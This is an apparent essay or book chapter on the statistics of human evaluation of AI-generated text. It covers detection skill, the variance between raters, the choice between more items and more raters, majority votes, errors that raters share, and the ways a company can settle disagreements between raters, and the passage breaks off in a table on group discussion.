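Familiarity with AI text can make people very good at recognising it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. Half were AI-generated, each with the same title as a human-written article.

In the first round of 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated. Five people who often used models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones. Confidence was a poor guide to skill, since the first group rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average and the second rated it at 4.4.

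The researchers found the first of these five by chance, in an initial group with mixed backgrounds, and then recruited four more people like her. All four did well, which is good evidence for such a small sample. But the five used the models for editing, copywriting or creative writing, so skill with prose may explain some of their advantage.

Over five rounds and 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong only once. One of them did much worse than the others in the later rounds, however. The table gives the share of AI articles that each correctly identified:

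| Source of the AI articles | This person | The other four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 90–97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93% | 87–100% |
| o1-pro | 17% | 90–100% |
| o1-pro, instructed to avoid signs of AI | 0% | 87–100% |

This person took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro often used both. A company with this person as its only rater would have had accurate judgments for three rounds and no warning that the fourth would be worse. These models all date from 2024, and the other four raters could also become less accurate when newer models no longer produce the patterns those raters look for.

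The five also noticed different things. Only one spotted that the models kept inventing people called Emily or Sarah, although one of those names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Russell and colleagues see this variety as one reason the majority vote did so well.

These results measure how well raters detect machine-written text, not how well they judge its quality. Detection has a right answer, and a person can reach it for reasons that have little to do with how good the text is. An obviously machine-written article may still be clear and accurate. The skilled detectors also knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes, so a flaw could be a clue that a person wrote the text.

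In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers preferred the prompted excerpts on quality, but trained readers marked them down. A detector could nearly always identify these excerpts as AI.

Familiarity with AI text also makes a blind comparison harder. Chakrabarty and Dhillon hid the source of each excerpt because readers tend to be prejudiced against writing they know is AI-generated. Hiding the source may not work with a rater who recognises the model's style, just as hiding the systems' names may not work once the employee recognises a template by its opening sentence.

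### What untrained raters missed, and what training did

In 2021, Karpinska and colleagues asked English teachers and untrained online workers to rate stories by people and by GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to a later account in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), when the two kinds of story were rated separately, the workers showed no preference for the human stories, but the teachers clearly preferred them.

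The 2023 paper reports a similar test. Teachers first rated GPT-2's stories and then 200 human ones, so a drift in their standards could have looked like a difference in quality. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three other teachers and shuffled the stories together. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on every quality except grammar, where two of the three still scored them higher. An online worker could thus miss faults in GPT-2's stories that teachers readily noticed.

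Also in 2021, Clark and colleagues tested whether untrained people could tell human text from AI text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, 780 online workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 58% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

The workers' reasons often contradicted each other. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer, others as a sign of a machine. Many assumed a machine couldn't write about feelings or family, although GPT-3 could do so easily.

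Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups of workers, using GPT-3's texts:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts with explanations | 55% |
| Three pairs of human and AI texts with explanations | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice texts also led people to pay more attention to content, which rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons they gave. The share of answers they marked as "definitely" human or machine rose from about 50% to 65%. Their confidence therefore grew much more than their accuracy, which is a risk for a company that gives its only rater a ten-minute briefing.

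Longer training may work better. Clark and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which trained raters correctly identified GPT-2 text 71% of the time, although the texts and the task were different. In Davis's speech-scoring study, training increased agreement even among experienced teachers. But better detection or agreement doesn't establish that raters have become better judges of quality. Training could also teach them the trainer's preferences.

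### Does higher agreement mean better judgment?

Readers can agree because they share a taste, or a bias that affects nearly everyone, so the trained readers' higher kappa (0.41 versus 0.08) does not show that they were the better judges.

In the GPT-3 experiments, where there was a right answer, raters who agreed more were not more accurate. Agreement was highest among raters who judged stories after receiving written advice, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, and they were right 50% of the time. Raters who judged stories after seeing practice texts had an alpha of 0.06 but were right 57% of the time. All of these alphas are low, so this is a weak test of what happens when agreement is high.

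Some arithmetic shows how a group that agrees more can judge worse. Suppose the company wants to know how much its customers in general would like each reply. It can ask editors, who share a professional taste that customers lack, or individual customers, whose tastes vary in no particular direction. The invented figures below divide up the variation in their scores:

| Source of variation | Editors | Customers |
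|---|---|---|
| How much customers in general like the reply | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Taste that the group shares | 0.3 | 0 |
| Individual taste and momentary slips | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Correlation between two raters in the group | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Correlation between one rater and customers in general | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The editors agree with each other more, but one editor predicts customers' opinions worse than one customer does. The correlation in the last row can't exceed the square root of the correlation above it, which is 0.71 for editors and 0.55 for customers. The customers reach their limit but the editors fall well short of theirs, so agreement limits how good one rater's judgment can be without guaranteeing that it is that good.

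The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study could easily have acquired a common taste, since they came from similar programmes and the human excerpts they judged were written by one another. They may have preferred those excerpts because they recognised skill, because they favoured the kind of prose their teachers reward, or both. They later preferred text from fine-tuned AI models, which makes simple loyalty to human writers an unlikely explanation. A shared taste remains possible, because those models were trained on work by the sort of writers such programmes admire.

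An outside measure could help separate a rater's skill from personal taste. For fiction, researchers could check whether experts' choices predict which stories readers finish or remember a month later. For the customer emails, the company could check whether a rater's preferred replies lead to fewer follow-up questions. These measures don't capture everything people mean by quality, but they would test whether the rater notices something that matters to other readers.

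### Whose judgment counts

Some researchers think general readers' preferences are a poor measure of literary quality. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) criticise a 2024 study in which online participants preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. About 90% of the participants seldom read poetry, and two-thirds didn't know the poet whose work they judged. The researchers argue that such readers favour poems they can understand at once and miss what makes a difficult poem last.

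Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues have a point about the poetry study, since a preference among people who rarely read poems doesn't establish that the AI poems are better by the standards of people who do. But they base their criticism on reception theory, which holds that readers help create a text's meaning through their own knowledge and background. On that view, an inexperienced reader's response is also a real response to the poem. The theory can explain why experienced and inexperienced readers differ, but it doesn't by itself show that one group's judgment should prevail.

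Marco and colleagues doubt that there is a universal standard of good writing, but some ratings are still more useful than others. A reader who misses half the plot through inattention is a bad judge by any standard, and a factual error is an error no matter who notices it.

For the rest, the right rater depends on who will read the text and why. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI imitations could compete with authors' books in the market, so they gave weight to general readers, who resemble the book-buying public more closely than trained readers do. The editor of a literary magazine would have more reason to ask the trained readers. The company may need the refunds clerk to check the facts in its emails and customers to judge the tone. The copy-editor's opinion of the tone would be useful only as far as it matched the customers' opinion.

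## What additional raters change

Once the company has decided whose opinion it wants, it has to decide how many of those people to ask. Splitting 400 pairs of replies among five people gives it a better idea of what other people would prefer than having one employee read them all, which gives a precise measure of only her own preference. The total amount of reading is about the same.

### Why more items can't replace more raters

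Suppose each rater compares an old reply with a new one and picks the better. The preference of rater $r$ on pair $i$ has four parts:

$$d_{ri} = \delta + t_r + q_i + e_{ri}$$

The term $\delta$ is the average preference for the old system among everyone the company could have asked, which is what the company wants to know. The term $t_r$ is the rater's lasting taste for one system, or her rater-by-system interaction. The term $q_i$ captures how some pairs favour the old system more than others do. Everything else goes into $e_{ri}$, including slips and her taste for a particular text.

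If $R$ raters share out $N$ different pairs equally, the variance of their average preference is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}{N}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part. Every new pair brings a fresh $q$ and a fresh $e$, so these tend to cancel as $N$ grows. A rater brings the same $t$ to every pair she reads, so only other raters can cancel it.

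Take an invented case in which the rater-by-system standard deviation is 8 percentage points. If people on average pick the old reply half the time, about two-thirds of raters would pick it between 42% and 58% of the time over a very long run of pairs. A single choice between two replies has a standard deviation of about 50 points. With 400 pairs, the standard errors (the typical error of the measured preference) are

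$$\text{one rater: } \sqrt{\frac{8^2}{1} + \frac{50^2}{400}} = 8.4 \qquad \text{five raters: } \sqrt{\frac{8^2}{5} + \frac{50^2}{400}} = 4.4$$

The five raters judge only 80 pairs each. The same calculation for other numbers of raters and pairs gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| | 100 pairs in total | 400 pairs | 1,600 pairs | Unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 9.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
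| 5 raters | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 raters | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Five raters who judge 20 pairs each get closer to the truth than one rater who judges 1,600.

Suppose the one employee picks the old reply in 58% of 400 pairs. The usual calculation treats her choices as independent and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 63%, which looks like a clear win for the old system. But that interval describes her own preference. The interval for people in general is about 42% to 74%, and the company can't calculate it from her data, because one rater's choices don't show how much raters differ. With five raters, the company can estimate the 8-point spread between raters from how much their results vary. That estimate is rough, so the 95% margin should be about 12 points instead of the 9 it would be if the company knew the true spread.

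### How large is the difference between raters?

Eight points may be optimistic. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology each judged 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before it answers (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). On average, the students preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, but one student preferred it 36.7% of the time and another 80%.

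With only 60 pairs each, some of that spread is due to chance. A statistical model that lets readers and pairs vary independently separates chance from lasting differences between readers. The median variance between readers was 0.38 on a log-odds scale, which is a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points near an even split. With that much variation, a single reader's standard error could not fall below about 15 points, however many pairs they judged.

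For numerical scores, older estimates come from Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They rescaled several large sets of human ratings to run from 0 to 1 and estimated how much raters differ in the gap they see between two systems. Most of the datasets had high variance, which they represented with a standard deviation of 0.11. They used 0.04 for low variance.

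Card and colleagues estimated the power of typical studies, meaning the chance that a study detects a real difference. In a sample of papers from a 2019 conference, 57% of the experiments collected three ratings per item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. In their high-variance simulations, studies with three raters and 100 items fell short of 80% power, the usual minimum, unless the true difference was at least about 0.2, which is almost a full point on a five-point scale.

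The variance formula gives nearly the same answer without a simulation. A study has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. When every rater scores every item from both systems, their estimates imply these smallest detectable differences:

| | 3 raters, 100 items | 3 raters, 1,000 items | 10 raters, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Low variance | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

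In the high-variance case, rating ten times as many items barely reduces the error, because differences between raters account for about 86% of the error variance in the original design.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. If each person gives one opinion, a sample of 100 people will detect the preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 must choose B before the result is statistically significant, so a significant result would show a preference of at least 72%, above the true 65%.

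### Scores for individual texts

So far, the company has wanted to compare two systems. If it wants to find the worst replies and rewrite them, it needs a reliable score for each reply, so several people have to read each one.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters' scores, when one rater's scores have reliability $\rho$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

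Reliability here is the ICC, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between texts. If it is 0.40 for one rater, it is

$$\rho_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.40}{1 + 2 \times 0.40} = 0.67 \qquad \rho_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.40}{1 + 4 \times 0.40} = 0.77$$

for three raters and for five. Ten raters would reach 0.87. The gains shrink because the first few extra raters remove most of the individual error.

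The formula assumes that raters are about equally good and that their errors are independent. Two employees who discuss each reply before scoring it will give similar scores, but the average of those scores contains less information than the average of two independent scores.

In the story study, the average of five readers' judgments had a reliability of about 0.27. Applying the formula in reverse gives 0.07 for one reader, which matches the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070 that the researchers calculated separately. An earlier study used the same criteria on stories that differed much more in quality, and its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60. Reaching 0.60 with the closely matched stories would have taken about 20 readers instead of seven.

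### Majority votes

For yes/no questions, researchers often take a majority vote. Suppose the question has a right answer, such as whether a reply gives the correct refund deadline, and each rater gets it right with probability $p$. A majority of three is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.70, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. With five raters it is 84%.

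These figures come from the same reasoning as the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which requires raters to make their mistakes independently. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, note that this assumption often fails in practice. One reason is that some items are harder than others. The table shows three invented ways in which a rater could be right 70% of the time:

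| | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every item with probability 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| Always right on 40% of items, guesses on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right 90% of the time on 60% of items, 40% of the time on the rest | 70% | 72% | 72% |

The last row includes misleading items, which most people judge incorrectly. Adding raters makes the panel more certain of the wrong answer on those items, and a panel of hundreds would be right only 60% of the time overall.

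Misleading items can even make a panel choose the worse of two systems. Resnick and colleagues prove that one rater can rank two automatic classifiers correctly where a panel of three reverses the order. In an invented example of this reversal, two programs check 100 replies for errors, of which 60 are easy to judge and 40 are misleading, as in the last row. Program A is always right, while Program B is wrong on 6 of the easy replies and 22 of the misleading ones.

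| | Truly correct | Matches one rater | Matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 100% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| Program B | 72% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

Program B gains from the larger panel because it makes the same mistakes as the panel. The margins are tiny, but the example shows that a majority is not necessarily a more reliable standard than a single rater.

Many questions about text have no right answer. If 60 of 100 customers find a reply cold, labeling it "cold" by majority vote discards the other 40 opinions. For such questions, Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing a program's judgments with those of one rater at a time and averaging the results. The program's score then drops more when it contradicts a judgment that nearly everyone shares than when it takes the less popular side of a nearly even split.

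### More items or more ratings per item?

A company that can afford 1,000 ratings could get one rating on each of 1,000 replies or ten on each of 100. If it only wants to know which system people prefer on average, spreading the ratings over more replies is usually better.

In the study of research reports, two experts agreed about 71% of the time. If the five raters in the 400-judgment case agreed as often, about 43% of the variance in a single choice would come from the pair of texts itself and would be common to everyone who read it. The standard error would be about 5.5 points if all five raters judged the same 80 pairs, compared with 4.4 if they judged 400 different pairs. The company would still want everyone to read some of the same pairs, perhaps 20, because it can't measure agreement otherwise.

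Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found the same thing with real translations. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese ones. Three translators rated each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by selecting subsets of the ratings. They then measured how often a repeat study would agree with the original, meaning that every statistically significant difference in the original went in the same direction in the repeat.

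Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. This doesn't support using a single rater, since they had six or seven translators for each language and generally recommend dividing the work equally among them.

How translations were assigned to raters mattered even more. Compared with random assignment, having the same translator judge every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German. A strict translator then lowers all the systems' scores together instead of penalising whichever system she happened to receive.

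Riley and colleagues also measured how similarly two translators ranked the systems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table also converts tau into the approximate share of system pairs that both translators put in the same order:

| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking on one document | 0.40 (70% of pairs) | 0.29 (65%) |
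| Ranking over all shared documents | 0.69 (85%) | 0.85 (93%) |

Translators who often disagreed about individual documents mostly agreed about which systems were better, although ranking was easier because some systems were much better than others. The English–Chinese translators agreed less than the others about individual documents but more about systems, so agreement about texts doesn't reliably predict agreement about systems.

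### Why other studies recommend many ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Using real datasets, such as toxicity ratings of online comments, they built a simulator that could produce any number of human ratings for any number of items. They then simulated responses from two models. Model A's responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's were slightly distorted. Since A really is better, a good study design should produce a low p-value when comparing the two.

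For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. With 1,000 items, a test based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting up to 100 ratings per item could work better than spreading the ratings over more items.

The conflict with the translation study comes partly from the measure, mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between a model's answer and the average human rating on each item. Noise in the human average creates a gap even for a perfect model, and these gaps don't cancel across items because absolute gaps can't be negative.

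Suppose individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1 point. Model A always gives the true average rating, and model B is always 0.3 points too high. The expected errors are then:

| Ratings per item | A's average error | B's average error | Apparent advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The real advantage is 0.30. With one rating per item, adding more items would make the 0.04 estimate more precise but no closer to 0.30. Collecting more ratings per item brings the human average closer to the truth, so more of the real difference shows up in the results.

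A simple preference rate doesn't have this problem, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Homan and colleagues also tested a measure they call "wins", the share of items on which A is closer than B to the human average. If A's error on an item moves from 0.10 to 0.11 while B's stays at 0.12, the mean absolute error changes but A still wins that item. Extra ratings per item therefore change few wins, and adding items helps more.

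### Keeping track of who gave each rating

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In real studies, one person usually rates many items and brings the same taste to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people judged the safety of all 350 conversations with a chatbot, which made it unusually well suited to this work. In another, each group of raters judged a batch of 20 online comments for toxicity.

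The researchers built thousands of imaginary studies by drawing items and ratings at random from these data. In one version, they drew each item's ratings separately and ignored who gave them. In the other, they drew whole raters, or batches with their raters, so that a person's habits carried over from item to item. They again compared a model that behaved like the raters with a worse one, made by randomly changing 30% of the first model's responses. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result, out of the sizes they tried, and the best number of ratings per item:

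| Data and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Tracking raters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, accuracy of the most common label | 5,000 (40 per item) | 5,000 (40 per item) |
| Safety, mean absolute error | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| Toxicity, accuracy of the most common label | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |

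Studies that ignore raters' identities look more conclusive than they are. Even where the number of ratings needed for significance stayed at 5,000, tracking raters raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. When the researchers changed only 20% of the worse model's responses, accuracy on the safety data reached significance with 25,000 ratings if they ignored raters, but not even with 50,000 if they tracked them.

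Treating the employee's 400 choices as the opinions of 400 people is an extreme case of the same mistake, and gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 8.4.

The best number of ratings per item is much less certain. With a total of 1,000 ratings, collecting 100 per item covers only ten conversations. That can work in a simulation, where the worse model's faults are scattered at random and any ten conversations are likely to include some. But a real model might handle refunds well and delivery complaints badly, and ten conversations could easily miss the problem. Riley and colleagues studied real systems' errors, which is probably another reason they favoured more items.

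The results that favour one rating per item also need caution. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the 123 safety raters, the results looked like those for toxicity, and they suggest that having few raters explains the pattern in both. If a comment has only a few real ratings, drawing 100 ratings from them mostly repeats the same opinions.

The simple rule about measures didn't fully hold either. Homan and colleagues concluded that the "wins" measure benefits more from extra items, but on the safety data it did best with 100 ratings per item. A company planning a large study would do better to run a small pilot to estimate its own variances than to copy a number from either paper.

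### Would other raters reach the same conclusion?

Researchers can test how much a result depends on individual raters by leaving each one out in turn. In the story study, removing any one of the seven students changed the overall preference for the reasoning models by at most 4.1 points. The researchers took this to confirm that no single reader drives the results.

But with seven raters, the change is bound to be small. If the average preference is $m$ and rater $r$'s own preference is $x_r$, removing her changes the average by

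$$\frac{m - x_r}{R - 1}$$

One student chose the reasoning model 80% of the time, 24.8 points above the group's average of 55.2%. Without that student, the average falls by the reported 4.1 points to 51.1%, so one person accounted for most of the group's preference for the reasoning models.

Leaving out one rater at a time can still give a useful standard error if the researcher combines all the resulting changes instead of looking only at the largest. The usual method, the jackknife, adds up the squared changes and multiplies the sum by $(R-1)/R$, where $R$ is the number of raters, to get the variance. The two most extreme students alone make the standard error at least 4.8 points, so a different group of seven could easily produce an overall preference of 55.2% even if readers in general had no preference.

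*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* exists in two versions, which show how much the treatment of raters can matter. In both, the students preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60.0% of the time when GPT-5 chose how long to reason. The longer version gives a 95% interval of 43.4% to 77.5%. The shorter version gives 52.6% to 69.5%, which would rule out an even split.

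Both versions describe a statistical model with variation between readers and between pairs, and neither explains why their intervals differ. A simple check favours the wider interval. If the 140 votes behind this result were independent, the interval would run from about 52% to 68%, nearly the same as the narrower one. The narrower interval therefore accounts for almost none of the variation between readers, which was large.

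The same thing happens across all 18 results in the study, which cover three pairs of models and six questions:

| How the researchers calculated uncertainty | Results that exclude an even split |
|---|---|
| Statistical model, shorter version | 11 |
| Resampling story pairs | 10 |
| Resampling readers | 5 |
| Statistical model, longer version | 5 |

Resampling means drawing pairs or readers at random from those in the study, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result many times. Resampling pairs shows how the result might change if the same seven students read other stories, while resampling readers shows how it might change if other students read the same stories. About half of the apparent findings disappear when readers are resampled.

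Repeating the evaluation with new people is a stronger test than resampling, which can only reuse the raters the study already has. In the invented case, suppose that people in general prefer the old system 55% of the time. Two separate studies of 400 pairs, each with one rater, would favour the same system only about 60% of the time, so a second employee could disagree with the first without either having been careless. With five raters in each study, the two studies would agree 78% of the time, and with twenty, 90%.

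### Errors that all raters share

Averaging only removes errors that differ between raters. If every rater scores the new system 3 points too low for the same reason, the average of a thousand raters will also be 3 points too low. The variance formula doesn't show this error because it measures only how far raters spread around their common average.

The earlier example of editors who share a taste and customers who don't shows how far this can mislead. The table adds an average of five people from each group:

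| | One editor | Five editors | One customer | Five customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with customers in general | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Five editors are more reliable than five customers but much worse at predicting customers' opinions. Even an unlimited number of editors would reach a correlation of only 0.63 with those opinions.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a shared error of this kind. Models wrote answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. A larger panel of similar raters would have the same weakness, so a confident but inaccurate system could consistently win by a wide margin.

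The story study gives a newer example of raters sharing a bias, though these raters are programs. Besides the seven students, the researchers used five versions of an automatic judge, built from three language models, to score the stories. Their combined scores had matched human ratings fairly well on older stories (a correlation of about 0.65). On the new pairs, the combined judge favoured the reasoning model in 59 of 60, while the students did so in 55.2% of their votes. All five versions favoured the reasoning model overall. They agreed with one another far more than the students did, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted them more.

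Sentence length may explain part of the judges' preference, because stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher scores, especially for engagement. But the students also tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.59 between sentence length and preference across the 60 pairs. Readers may enjoy shorter sentences, or they may mistake them for depth. Adding more students from the same university couldn't show which explanation is right, because they would probably respond to the sentences in the same way.

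A program can also score well by repeating the raters' mistakes. Resnick and colleagues describe a set of labels that is right 90% of the time. A program that is always right would match 90% of those labels. So would a program that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all of the raters' mistakes and makes as many of its own.

Adding raters won't reveal an error they all share. To look for one, the company could write a confident and a cautious version of the same answer and check whether raters find different numbers of mistakes in them. It could also compare the ratings with an outside measure, such as the number of follow-up questions from customers.

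The way the company presents the replies can also create a shared error. If five employees each read sixty replies in a row, all five may tire of a stock apology that wouldn't bother a customer. Adding twenty more raters who read the same way would make the result look more reliable without removing the error. The company could check for this by giving each rater only one or two replies, which would take many more raters but little time from each.

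## How disagreements are settled

The company needs one label for each reply to decide which replies to rewrite, even when its raters disagree. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two raters, so the company needs another way to choose the label.

Suppose two employees read the same 100 replies. One flags 12 as faulty, the other flags 8, and only 3 replies get a flag from both. They also agree that 83 are fine, which leaves 14 in dispute. Depending on the rule, the fault rate could be anything from 3% to 17%:

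| Rule | What goes in | When a reply counts as faulty | Faulty replies | What the final label hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Two separate judgments | At least one rater flags it | 17 | Whether the other rater agreed |
| Both | Two separate judgments | Both raters flag it | 3 | The 14 replies that one person objected to |
| Third rater | Two judgments, plus a third on the disputed replies | Two people flag it | 3 to 17 | That the vote was split |
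| Senior arbiter | Two judgments, plus a ruling on the disputed replies | Both raters flag it, or the arbiter rules it faulty | 3 to 17 | Both original opinions on the disputed replies |
| Discussion | Two judgments and the reasons for them | Both raters flag it at first, or agree on a flag after talking | 3 to 17 | Who gave way, and why |

### Either rater or both

If the fault has a right answer, such as a wrong refund deadline, the choice between "either" and "both" trades missed faults against false alarms. Say that 10 of the 100 replies really are faulty, and that each rater catches 70% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If raters make their mistakes independently, the average results are:

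| | Faulty replies caught (of 10) | Good replies flagged (of 90) | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 7.0 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Either of two | 9.1 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| Both of two | 4.9 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Third rater breaks ties | 7.8 | 0.7 | 8.5 |

The company should accept a flag from either rater if a missed error would do serious harm and a second look takes little time. Requiring both raters to flag an error makes more sense if every flag triggers a rewrite that takes a lot of work.

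The rule can also change which system looks worse. Suppose the 100 replies above are from the new system, and the same employees also read 100 replies from the old one. Each flags 9, including 6 that both flag. The new system then has more faulty replies than the old one if a flag from either employee is enough (17 against 12), but fewer if both must flag a reply (3 against 6).

Neither rate means much unless the study also gives the number of raters. If each rater flagged a random 10% of replies, 19% of replies would be flagged by at least one of two raters, and 41% by at least one of five. The average share flagged per rater would stay at 10% regardless of the number of raters.

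The number of faulty items found in a benchmark can depend heavily on whether one rater's objection is enough or both raters must agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots can tell when a user's remembered preference should affect an answer. GPT-5.5 wrote the test situations and four possible replies to each, and two raters independently checked a revised sample of 400 situations. Both raters found no acceptable reply in 20 situations (5%), and at least one rater found none in 46 (11.5%). One rater also found three requests that were unnatural or impossible to answer, and the other found six different ones, so the count is nine if one objection is enough and zero if both raters must agree.

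### A third rater or a senior arbiter

With numerical scores, there are several ways to use a third opinion. Ahmadi (2019), in *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, describes three that testing programmes use. The parity method averages all three scores. The tertium quid method averages the third score with whichever original score is closer and drops the other. The expert judgment method keeps only the third score. If two raters give an essay 2 and 5, a third gives it 4, and the pass mark is 4, the results are:

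| Method | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the original two | 3.5 | Fail |
| Parity | 3.67 | Fail |
| Tertium quid | 4.5 | Pass |
| Expert judgment | 4 | Pass |

Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four methods that American testing agencies commonly used to resolve differences between raters' scores. Some methods were associated with higher reliability than others, and some may have inflated it artificially. The choice of method could also change how many papers passed.

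Dropping the outlying score can inflate reliability. If three people scored essays by rolling a die, the first two scores would differ by 1.9 points on average, but the third would differ from the nearer of them by only 1.2. The remaining scores would look more consistent even though all of them were random. A 2003 study by Johnson and others, as summarised by Ahmadi, found that averaging all three scores (parity) and dropping the outlier (tertium quid) had similar reliability and validity, with slightly lower validity for tertium quid. So there is little sign that dropping the outlier brings scores closer to the truth.

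A third rater who sees only disputed items can't correct mistakes that the first two share. In the refund example, both raters would miss about one of the ten faulty replies, and the third would never see it. *When raters disagree, then what* (2002) found a similar gap in the April 1997 scoring session of the Test of Spoken English, which used a third rating to resolve discrepancies. The paper concluded that resolving obvious disagreements is useful but can miss other anomalous ratings. It recommended also using a statistical model to flag unusual sets of ratings for an expert to review.

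Testing programmes often can't afford to have two people read every response. Pearson's scoring software can send a random 20% of responses to a second rater, and any mismatches then go to a "resolution read". Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* gives 10–20% as the typical share and warns that resolving disagreements is a problem when only some responses get a second reading. If the second employee read only 20 of the 100 replies, the company would expect to find about three of the 14 disputes. The other 11 would keep the first employee's label because nobody checked them. A partial second reading is therefore a poor way to correct labels, though it works well for estimating how often raters disagree.

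A senior arbiter may know the refund rules better than the first two raters and can look up the answer to a factual dispute. On a question of taste, the arbiter is just one more rater, but their opinion alone decides every disputed reply. Suppose the first two raters judge 100 replies from the old system and 100 from the new one, and for each system they agree that 3 replies are faulty and disagree about 14. An arbiter who dislikes templates might rule against 4 of the old system's disputed replies and 10 of the new system's, which gives fault rates of 7% and 13%. The whole difference comes from one person's taste, although the company could truthfully report that three people took part. Dividing the disputed replies among several arbiters would make the result depend less on any one of them.

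### Talking it through

Raters can also settle a disagreement by explaining their judgments to each other. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested when this works. The study recruited 316 online workers for two tasks, both with human-written texts. In one, the workers used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. In the other, they decided whether a product review was sarcastic, without an agreed definition of sarcasm.

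Each worker first labeled ten texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed the text under pseudonyms in an online chat with two rounds. Afterwards, each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. In about a third of the 308 groups they analyzed, one member had dropped out, leaving two people who disagreed.

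A statistical model estimated how features of a group changed the odds that it would reach agreement. I have converted its coefficients into multipliers, so 0.5 means that the odds were halved:

| Feature of the group | Odds of agreement multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Every member, compared with none, blamed personal taste | 0.12 |
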